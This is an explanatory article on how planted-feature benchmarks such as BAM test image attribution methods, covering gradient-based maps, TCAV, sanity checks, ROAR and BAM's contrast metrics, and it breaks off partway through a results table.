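# Planted-feature benchmarks for testing attribution methods

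## Attribution maps and why their correctness is hard to check

Planted-feature benchmarks test attribution methods, which try to show which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. With an ordinary trained model, nobody knows which parts mattered, so nobody can check a method's answer against the correct one. Benchmark builders therefore insert a feature into the images, such as a pasted object, a written word or a watermark, and arrange the training so that they know something in advance about how much that feature matters to the model.

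Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a score for each class they can recognise, such as "zebra" or "cab". These scores are called logits before the network converts them into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the output. An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel or region of the picture a score meant to measure how much it mattered to one of the class scores. People usually view the map as a heatmap.

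### How the methods compute their scores

The plain gradient map for class $c$ on image $x$ is the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x$, where $S_c(x)$ is the class's score. It shows how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. These maps tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this happens because the derivative changes sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps.

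A derivative measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In a linear model with score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient with respect to feature $i$ is the weight $w_i$, but the feature contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score. Gradient times input extends this idea to networks by multiplying each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Pixels with value zero therefore always receive an attribution of zero. If black is encoded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background will not highlight the ball.

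Gradients also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero even though $x$ is the only thing that produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ (for images, usually a black picture), moves in a straight line to the real image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

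$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to the class score at the image minus the class score at the baseline. In the example, $x$ gets the full difference of 1.

Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero as the derivative passes backwards through the network's ReLU units. This leaves only positive influences and produces very crisp images. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of coarse grids, each showing how strongly the layer responds to some pattern at each location. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values.

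LIME and SHAP need no gradients. For images, they commonly divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and record how the model's output changes when patches are removed. LIME fits a simple linear model to those changes and uses its weights as the scores. SHAP estimates each patch's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the average change in the output when the patch is added, taken over every possible order of adding the patches. Computing it exactly is usually impractical because $n$ patches can be added in $n!$ orders.

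*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, which scores concepts instead of pixels. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations at one layer to tell the two sets apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which the class score rises as the activations move in that direction. Random pictures alone would also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

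These definitions can disagree even when the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ and an actual input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley average gives each input half, and they call it somewhat subjective to prefer either. A test that required exact scores would therefore have to choose one definition. It is easier to defend a weaker requirement, such as the one in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, where Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation is bad if it highlights features the model completely ignores, whatever attribution means.

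### Looking right and being right

The same paper illustrates why a person cannot judge a map by eye. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, which prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Most stamped images show cancer, so the network can do well by reading the stamp. If it does, a correct map would highlight the corner, which would look broken to a radiologist, who would be happier with a false map that highlights a shadow in the lung. If the network had instead learned to judge the tissue, the lung map would be correct. Researchers call agreement with human expectation plausibility and agreement with what the model does faithfulness, and the radiologist can only assess plausibility.

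A cue similar to the timestamp appeared in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients for pneumonia risk by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (0.5 is chance, 1 a perfect ranking). A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on over 99.9% of the images from each site, partly because it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

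That shows the cue was available, but not that the trained model relied on it. Better evidence of reliance comes from training sets in which Zech and colleagues controlled the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rates at Mount Sinai and NIH were equal, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.641 on images from the third.

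DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found attribution maps that looked odd but turned out to be right. Their maps for COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that tell left from right on an X-ray. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker and changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

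A plausible map is poor grounds for trusting the decision it accompanies. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how far Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated a network's correct positive findings from its wrong ones. At the training hospital, the AUC for their convolutional network was 0.484, close to chance, compared with 0.646 for the network's own confidence margin. At a Vietnamese test site the map measure reached 0.618, but the margin still did better. These results don't show that the maps are unfaithful, since a network may rely on the chest and still get the diagnosis wrong. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found that training a network to move its attribution onto regions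 marked by experts had no strong relation to how well it generalised.

### Two kinds of ground truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. Data ground truth is the set of features that carry information about the label, given how the data were generated. Model ground truth is the set of features that actually influence the trained model's output, whether or not they are a sensible basis for the decision. In the timestamp example, the data ground truth includes both the tumour and the stamp, and the network may use either or both. A network may even use a feature with no statistical link to the label, called a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another feature.

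An attribution map is meant to describe the model, so it should be checked against ground truth about the model. Outlines drawn by experts are inadequate for this because a network can legitimately use context outside them. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a butterfly picture in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. A score that counted only attribution inside the butterfly's outline would penalize the attribution to the leaf.

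Removing the leaf from the picture and measuring how the network's output changes may not show whether the map is correct. Something has to fill the hole, and the filled picture may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's response may be erratic. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between a misbehaving method, a misbehaving model and an artefact of altering the picture.

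### Checks that need no answer key

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by testing only whether a map depends on the model, which is a weaker requirement than correctness. Its parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compares the new maps with the original. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explained what it learned should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the example image remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. A second test compares maps from a network trained on true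 labels with maps from one that has memorised shuffled labels. Gradient maps changed substantially in this test too.

The unchanging maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no model. That helps explain why they had seemed convincing. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which draw people's attention, so the maps tend to fit human experience whatever the network is doing.

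The randomisation test can rule out an attribution method but cannot show that its maps are correct. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass. Grad-CAM also passed in the chest X-ray study. Yet for the convolutional network, Chapagai and colleagues found that LIME's concentration on the chest correlated only weakly with that of Grad-CAM and SHAP (0.063 to 0.454), and passing the test does not show which of these methods to believe.

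Deletion tests try to measure correctness more directly. They blank out the pixels that a map scores highest and measure how far the classifier's performance falls, since a good map should find the pixels the classifier needs. This brings back the out-of-distribution problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the problem is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on clean images dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. The degraded images therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from their being unlike the images it was trained on.

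Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore deletes the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from random deletion. They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone. On three photograph datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion, and usually worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat random deletion either, but two variants of it did, by a wide margin. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

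Retraining produces a different network from the one the map was explaining. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that uses only feature $x_1$. If $x_1$ is deleted and the model is retrained, the new model may reach the same accuracy using $x_2$, in which case ROAR rejects a correct map. Deletion without retraining can also mislead. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so that feature appears useless. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also pick up cues from where the missing pixels are.

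Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report the most serious problem for ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They attribute the improvement to a bias in favour of blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues had themselves noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so some of the difference in scores may reflect the shape of the deleted area.

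### Captions as a planted feature

Experimenters who add a feature to images can remove it without guessing what was behind it, and they can control how well it predicts the label. Kim and colleagues used this to test TCAV. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote the class name at the bottom of each. A noise level $p$ set the chance that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right name, so every caption was right at $p = 0$ and every caption was replaced at $p = 1$. They trained four networks, each on images with a different noise level.

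Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To estimate which it used, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on images without captions. Accuracy should stay high if a network relied on the picture and fall if it relied on the caption. For cucumbers, the result depended on the noise level, with accuracy on caption-free images rising as the captions became less reliable. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every noise level, even when the captions were always correct. Someone who assumed that maps for cabs should highlight the planted caption because it predicted the label would therefore have marked correct maps as errors.

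TCAV scores followed the same pattern for both classes. To test attribution maps, the team showed 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise, made with two map methods. In each task, a worker saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. Workers rated the correct cue as more important 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were about as likely to call themselves very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one map method conveyed the right cue, the other did not.

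The 52% may reflect wrong maps, workers misreading good ones, or both. The answer key is also approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture was enough for the network, but the network may still have used the caption when there was one. The experiment does rank two cues within a network without using any attribution method. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, name the experiment as the work most relevant to their own benchmark, BAM, which replaces the human readers with numerical metrics.

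## Relative importance and the BAM dataset

The caption experiment could show which of two cues a network relied on more, but not how much it relied on either. BAM's test is designed around this limit. Yang and Kim, then at Google Brain, assume that nobody knows a feature's absolute importance, meaning exactly how much it matters to a network. But experimenters can control its relative importance, meaning whether it matters more to one network than to another, by changing how often it appears in the training images of each class. An attribution method should give the feature a higher score in the network that relies on it more. If the scores come out the other way round, the method has made a mistake, and experimenters can tell this without knowing the correct scores.

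Yang and Kim's simplest example is a grey square pasted into every training image of every class. The square carries no information about the class, so it should matter less to the network's prediction than the part of the image it covers. The same should be true of a dog pasted into every image, provided the original images contain nothing like a dog. Yang and Kim prefer the dog because people recognise it, so a map that wrongly highlights it is more likely to mislead them.

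Yang and Kim made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the paper, *BIM: Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Interpretability Methods with Ground Truth* (2019). They called a feature that appears in every class unimportant outright, and proposed testing methods on an absolute scale as well as a relative one. By November 2019 they had put "relative feature importance" in the title and conceded in the text that absolute importance is unknown.

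### Pasting objects into scenes

The images combine objects from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with pixel-level object outlines, with scenes from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs of places such as bedrooms and corn fields. Yang and Kim cut out objects from ten MSCOCO classes, including backpacks, birds and dogs, and pasted them into scenes from ten MiniPlaces classes. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and put it at a random location. They left out scenes that already contained anything from the ten object classes. Because they kept the outline of each cut-out, they know exactly which pixels belong to the object.

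Every object class appears in every scene class equally often, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairs and 100,000 images in all. Knowing the object is therefore no help in guessing the scene. If $L_o$ is the object label and $L_s$ the scene label, then

$$P(L_s = s \mid L_o = o) = P(L_s = s) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

for every object $o$ and scene $s$. A network that used only the object would name the right scene 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

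Each image has two correct labels, so Yang and Kim could train two classifiers on the same images, an object model on the object labels and a scene model on the scene labels. Both models are ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Yang and Kim then trained all the layers further on a random 90% of the BAM images and kept the rest for testing.

### Checking the two models

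To find out what each network used, Yang and Kim tested both on images missing either the object or the scene. They removed the object by using the original photograph, and removed the scene by filling everything around the object with grey.

The object model scored 91.1% on full images and 9.7% on scenes alone. The scene model scored 94.0% on full images, 95.5% on scenes alone and 9.8% on objects alone. Each model therefore performed at chance when it was given only the part of the image that its labels did not describe. *BIM* reports that the object model also scored 93.1% on objects against grey, so a grey background does not by itself make a network of this kind inaccurate. These results are good evidence that objects matter far more to the object model than to the scene model.

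*BIM* also reports that about 98% of each network's correct predictions stayed correct when the irrelevant part of the picture was removed. Yang and Kim measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's outputs before and after the removal, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The median was about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ for both networks where the prediction stayed the same, and 2.2 for the object model and 1.0 for the scene model where it changed. The irrelevant part therefore had almost no effect on the output for most images, but a large effect for a small minority.

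Yang and Kim also conclude from the scene model alone that the object matters less to it than the patch of scene underneath. They argue this because accuracy rises from 94.0% to 95.5% when the object is removed and the patch is restored. On 10,000 test images, that is a net gain of about 150 correct answers, too many to attribute to chance. The model's confidence also rose in a large majority of the images that it classified correctly (86.7% in the paper's text, though apparently 79.5% in its table).

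This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the two models. *BIM* reported that accuracy fell slightly, to 93.6%, when the object was removed, instead of rising. The change is small in both versions, presumably because the rest of the scene is usually enough to recognise the place. If so, the covered patch must often matter little too. It is reasonable to say that the patch matters more than the object on average, but in a particular image the patch may be blank wall.

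### Ten models with a planted dog

Comparing the object model with the scene model is an easy test, because the objects are essential to the object model and almost irrelevant to the scene model. Yang and Kim also wanted cases in between, so they define a common feature as a set of pixels with some recognisable meaning, such as a dog, that appears in every training image of one or more classes. Its commonality, $k$, is the number of those classes divided by the total number of classes. For the original scene model, the pasted objects are a common feature with $k = 1$.

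They then built ten new training sets of 10,000 images each and trained one scene model on each. At $k = 0.1$, every bamboo forest image contains a dog and no other scene does. At $k = 0.2$, dogs appear in one more class, and so on until every scene has a dog at $k = 1.0$. The classes without dogs contain no pasted object, according to the PyPI page for the *BAM* code. A network could therefore respond to any sign of pasting, such as an unnaturally sharp outline, instead of to features specific to dogs, in which case an attribution map that highlighted only the outline might be right.

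With ten equally common classes, the probability that an image with a dog shows a bamboo forest is

$$P(\text{bamboo forest} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{1}{10k}.$$

It falls from 1 at $k = 0.1$ to 0.2 at $k = 0.5$ and to 0.1, the level of guessing, at $k = 1.0$. Yang and Kim expected reliance on the dog to decline in the same way. To check, they measured each network's accuracy on bamboo forests with the dog and then without it. The table gives eight of the ten results. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 15 points at $k = 0.3$ and did not change it at $k = 0.8$.

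| Commonality $k$ | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim correctly write that the drop "generally decreases as $k$ increases", but almost all of the decrease happens between $k = 0.6$ and $k = 0.7$. Up to $k = 0.6$ the drops lie between 14 and 21 points and average 18. From $k = 0.7$ onwards they average zero. The correlation of −0.87 between $k$ and the drop does not show that the decline is steady, since a perfect two-level step at the same place would give −0.85.

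The differences within each level are probably noise. Each test set is a tenth of a 10,000-image set and has only about 100 bamboo forests, and at 78% accuracy the standard error on 100 images is about 4 points. There is also only one trained network for each value of $k$, so the variation in the drops across training seeds is unknown.

So Yang and Kim can precisely control how often the dog appears, but not how much the network relies on it. Their data support the claim that the dog matters more to any of the six low-$k$ models than to any of the four high-$k$ ones, which orders 24 of the 45 possible pairs of models. The accuracy check doesn't firmly order the other 21 pairs, so an attribution method that ranked the $k = 0.2$ model below the $k = 0.4$ model would not clearly be wrong.

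The step may come from the removal test itself. For every $k$ below 1, all the training images without a dog belonged to classes other than bamboo forest, so a missing dog was equally conclusive evidence against bamboo forest at $k = 0.1$ and $k = 0.9$. But between those two values, the number of dog-free classes that the network could choose instead falls from nine to one. If the scenes that look most like bamboo forests all had dogs by $k = 0.7$, removing the dog would no longer push the network towards a plausible wrong answer.

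A similar experiment lends some support to that conjecture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, pasted an object into MiniPlaces scenes and trained classifiers on them to choose between two classes. The classifiers tended to ignore the object unless the two classes were easy to confuse. How much a network relies on a planted feature seems to depend on how hard the classes are to tell apart without it, as well as on how well the feature predicts the label.

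The results at $k = 0.1$ support the same conclusion. The dog alone would have identified every bamboo forest in that training set, yet the network still recognised 78% of them without the dog, so it had evidently learned the scenery as well. Zhou and colleagues object to BAM partly because a model can rely on the background alone even when the foreground predicts the label. The accuracy check partly answers this objection, because the 19-point drop shows that this network made some use of the dog.

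The BAM package includes the ten dog models, the object and scene models, and a model trained on scenes with nothing pasted in. Users download MSCOCO and MiniPlaces themselves and run a script to assemble the images. The set supplied for comparing the ten dog models has 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms, but the published accuracy check used bamboo forests. Anyone who uses that set should repeat the check for bedrooms, because if a model's training images had no dogs in bedrooms, a dog would be evidence against "bedroom". An older package, described on the PyPI page for *BIM*, has the same image sets under that earlier name.

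### What an order can test

Suppose a dog's true importance is $I_1$ in one network and a smaller amount, $I_2$, in another. A method that gives the dog scores $A_1$ and $A_2$ in these networks passes a relative test if $A_1 > A_2$. The test does not require knowing $I_1$ or $I_2$, or choosing between definitions of importance that give the same order but different amounts.

The comparison also avoids setting one method's raw scores against another's. As *BIM* points out, a score of 0.3 may mark an important feature in one method and an unimportant one in another. A useless method that returned zero for every pixel would win a test that only required a low score for the common feature, but it fails a relative test because its scores do not differ between the networks. BAM's metrics quantify these comparisons, though they still assume that a single method's scores mean the same thing for two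 different networks.

But a relative test cannot detect an error that leaves the order intact. A method that reports $A = aI + b$, with $a$ greater than zero, passes however large $b$ is. It could give the dog a high score in a network that ignores dogs, as long as it gave the dog a higher one in a network that uses them. The test also doesn't show whether the method has spread its scores correctly over the dog's head, legs and outline.

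Goyal and colleagues, a group that includes Kim, provide an example of this. They measured an object's effect directly, using a quantity they call the causal concept effect:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's score for image $I$. Under $do(C = 1)$, the experimenters put the object into the image regardless of the image's class, and under $do(C = 0)$, they leave it out and keep everything else the same. The effect is the average difference in score between the two versions.

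The researchers chose bathrooms and showers, the two classes that the classifier found hardest to tell apart, and pasted a single object into the images at a fixed size and position. By varying how often the object appeared in each class, they trained networks that relied on it to different degrees. They also computed TCAV scores for the object.

| Bathrooms with object | Showers with object | Measured effect | TCAV score |
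|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.130 | 0.723 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.604 | 0.988 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 |

TCAV puts the four networks in the right order, so it would pass any relative test on them. But its score is already 0.723 for the network in which the object has little effect. In a simpler experiment, a classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and Goyal and colleagues made 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars red. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the classifier, but the TCAV score for colour was 0.76. The score is a share of images, so it need not equal the size of the effect. But a user who took 0.76 to mean that colour mattered would be wrong, and a test of order alone would not reveal the mistake.

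These measurements also show that absolute importance is not entirely unknown. Experimenters who control the pasting can measure a whole object's average effect on a network's output, and in the bathroom networks that effect varied much more gradually than the drops did across BAM's ten dog models. However, they still don't know the correct score for each pixel, and the measured effect includes the effect of the object hiding part of the scene.

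Later papers that use BAM have not always kept to the relative claim. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021), which presents an image classifier that produces its own attribution maps, treats a map as reasonable only if it highlights the object when the labels are objects and the scene when they are scenes. Given how the object and scene models performed on half-pictures, this is close to true on average, but it can be wrong for a particular image. In *BIM*, removing the object changed 1.7% of the scene model's correct predictions, and for those images a map that highlighted the object could have been correct.

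Publications disagree about whether BAM provides ground truth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, describes it as a dataset from which users can form ground-truth explanations, while a comparison table in *XAI-Units* (2025), which introduces a later benchmark, lists it as having no ground truth. The disagreement is mostly about what "ground truth" means. For certain pairs of networks, BAM establishes which one should give a feature more importance, but it doesn't provide a correct attribution map for any image.

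## Metrics that compare pairs of models and pairs of images

BAM's metrics turn an expected order, such as "the dog should score higher in the object model than in the scene model", into a number for each attribution method. Yang and Kim first reduce a map to a single value, the average attribution inside the region $R$ that the pasted object covers. If $a_i(f,x)$ is the score that a method gives to pixel $i$ when it explains the output of network $f$ on image $x$, the average is

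$$g_R(f,x)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}a_i(f,x),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of pixels in the region. Dividing by $|R|$ stops a large dog from scoring higher than a small one merely because it has more pixels.

Yang and Kim use only images that the network classifies correctly, so that the classifier's mistakes don't count against the attribution method. They also discard all negative scores, because they are looking for false positives, meaning high attributions to something that matters little to the network. Discarding negative scores affects the results for some methods more than others.

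### The three comparisons

The model contrast score (MCS) compares two networks on the same images. Let $G_R(f)$ be the average of $g_R(f,x)$ over those images. Then

$$\mathrm{MCS}=G_R(f_1)-G_R(f_2),$$

where $f_1$ is the network that relies more on the object. In the main version, $f_1$ is the object model and $f_2$ is the scene model, and a higher score is better. A second version compares each of the ten dog models with the one trained on dogs in every scene. The contrast should shrink as dogs become more common in training.

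The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene model, $f_s$, and changes the image. Each pair consists of a scene with a pasted object and the same scene without it. The region $R$ is the same set of pixels in both, but it contains, say, a dog in one and bamboo in the other. Yang and Kim expect the region to score lower when it contains the dog, and IDR is the share of the $N$ pairs in which it does:

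$$\mathrm{IDR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[g_R(f_s,x_j^{\text{with}})<g_R(f_s,x_j^{\text{without}})\right]$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Randomly chosen regions give an IDR of about 50%.

The input independence rate (IIR) compares two images that look different to a person but produce nearly the same output from the network. Yang and Kim reason that if the output barely changes, the explanation shouldn't change much either. According to the PyPI page for the BAM code, this test uses 100 pictures of bamboo forests and a network trained on scenes with nothing pasted in.

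To make the second image of each pair, Yang and Kim need a dog that is plainly visible but has almost no effect on the network. They start with a picture of a dog on the scene and treat the resulting change in the pixels, $\delta$, as adjustable. With the network's weights fixed, they adjust $\delta$ to reduce

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2-\eta_1\|\delta\|^2+\mathcal{R}(\delta),$$

where $f(x)$ here stands for the network's whole list of logits. The first term is the squared difference between the logits with and without the dog. The easiest way to make it zero would be to remove the dog, so the second term, with $\eta_1=0.01$, favours large changes to the pixels. The last term discourages impossible pixel values and changes outside the dog's region.

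The adjustment is ordinary gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, then changes all the pixels slightly to lower it. Because the process starts from an image of a dog, the result still looks like one. In Yang and Kim's example, the squared difference in logits is only 0.2 and the dog is easy to see.

IIR is the share of images for which adding this patch changes the region's average attribution by less than a threshold $t$, which Yang and Kim set at 10%:

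$$\mathrm{IIR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{|g_R(f,x_j+\delta_j)-g_R(f,x_j)|}{g_R(f,x_j)}<t\right]$$

The test requires a stable score for the patch, whereas IDR requires a low score for the pasted object. Yang and Kim explain the difference by how the two features are created. Training on scenes with uninformative objects makes the scene model insensitive to those objects, so their attribution should be small. Optimising the patch doesn't alter the network; it only finds a change to the image that the network doesn't respond to. The region may have mattered before that change and may matter just as much afterwards.

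### A worked example and two useless maps

Suppose that an attribution method gives the following average scores to the dog's region in four images. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Object model, dog present | Scene model, dog present | Scene model, dog absent | Before optimised patch | After optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
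| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The dog's average score is 0.60 in the object model and 0.20 in the scene model, so MCS is 0.40. In the scene model, the region scores lower with the dog than without it in three of the four images (A, B and D), so IDR is 75%. The optimised patch changes the region's score by 5% in A, 25% in B, 6% in C and 20% in D. Only A and C are under the 10% threshold, so IIR is 50%.

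A map that gives every pixel a score of 0.5, whatever the image or network, has an MCS of 0 because the two networks get the same score. Its IDR is also 0, because IDR requires one score to be lower than another, and here all scores are equal. But adding a patch never changes the map, so its IIR is 100%, and a ranking based on IIR alone would place it above every real method.

An edge detector also does not use the network, so its MCS is 0 when both models are tested on the same images. Its IDR and IIR depend on the images. Pasting a dog onto a clear sky adds edges and raises the region's score, which counts as a failure under IDR. Pasting a smooth-coated dog over dense bamboo may remove edges, which counts as a success. A program that highlighted smooth areas would tend to succeed where the edge detector failed, so either program could get a respectable IDR on the right set of photographs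 without using any information about the network. Either could also get a respectable IIR if the optimised dog had about as many edges as the bamboo behind it.

A high MCS doesn't guarantee that a method can locate the object, either. A program that gave every pixel a score of 1 when explaining the object model and 0 when explaining the scene model would get an MCS of 1. IDR would reveal the problem, because the program would give the region a score of 0 for the scene model with or without the dog.

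Simple arithmetic can also change the scores without adding any information about the network. Adding 0.5 to every number in the table leaves MCS at 0.40 and IDR at 75%, but raises IIR from 50% to 100%, because the same changes are now smaller relative to the numbers in the table. Doubling every number doubles MCS and leaves the other two unchanged. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, as Yang and Kim do when they display maps, would undo both operations, but methods can still spread their values differently within that range.

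### The results in 2019

Yang and Kim tested Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation. They also used MCS to test TCAV by comparing its score for the dog concept in the two networks. IDR and IIR don't apply to TCAV because it describes a whole class rather than an individual image.

TCAV and Grad-CAM had the highest MCS, measured on 10,000 images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored best on both IDR and IIR, each measured on 100 images. The plain gradient did poorly on MCS, and Yang and Kim cite this as evidence that the metrics complement one another. In the IIR test, every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient changed its score for the dog's region by more than 10% in over 80% of the images, a result Yang and Kim call alarming.

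With only 100 images, small differences in IDR or IIR are not meaningful. TCAV's lead on MCS is also hard to interpret, because its score is a fraction of images while the other methods' scores are averages over pixels. When Yang and Kim replaced the dog concept with random directions, the TCAV contrast between the two networks was −0.3, when ideally it would be zero. A contrast of that size could therefore arise without any meaningful concept.

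For the ten dog models, Yang and Kim calculated the correlation between each method's contrast and the drop in accuracy when they removed the dog. TCAV had the highest correlation, followed closely by Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation barely changed from one model to the next, and the dog's edges stayed visible in all its maps. This is consistent with its failure in the parameter randomisation test.

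The correlations are less informative than they appear, because almost all of the decrease in the accuracy drops occurs between the sixth and seventh models. A method that gave one score to the first six models and a lower score to the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with the published drops, compared with 0.87 for a method whose score fell in a straight line. A method can therefore get a high correlation by matching this one change, whether or not it correctly orders the models within each group.

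### MCS and the scale of the scores

MCS doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing methods that use different scales, because the difference between two models' scores is still in the method's own units.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, found that the problem had a large effect in practice. They built a bigger version of BAM with 53 object classes and 100 scene classes, and used 378,830 images for testing. They trained ResNet-50 and the older VGG16, and compared five attribution methods, including contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP), which Yang and Kim had not tested. CEBP traces positive influences backwards through the network for the chosen class and subtracts those for all other classes.

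On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM gave the object an average score of 0.754 in the object model and 0.261 in the scene model. The plain gradient gave it 0.090 and 0.019. The MCS, which is the difference between the two scores, was therefore about seven times as high for Grad-CAM. But the gradient distinguished the models better in proportion, since its score was nearly five times as high in the object model as in the scene model, compared with about three times for Grad-CAM.

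Li and colleagues called the comparison unfair to methods with smaller scores and proposed the model contrast ratio (MCR), which divides the object's attribution by the total attribution in the map before comparing the two networks. The table below shows their results. They define IDR as a failure rate, so their IDR figures are subtracted from 100% to match BAM's definition.

| Method | MCS, ResNet-50 | MCS, VGG16 | MCR, ResNet-50 | MCR, VGG16 | IDR, ResNet-50 | IDR, VGG16 |
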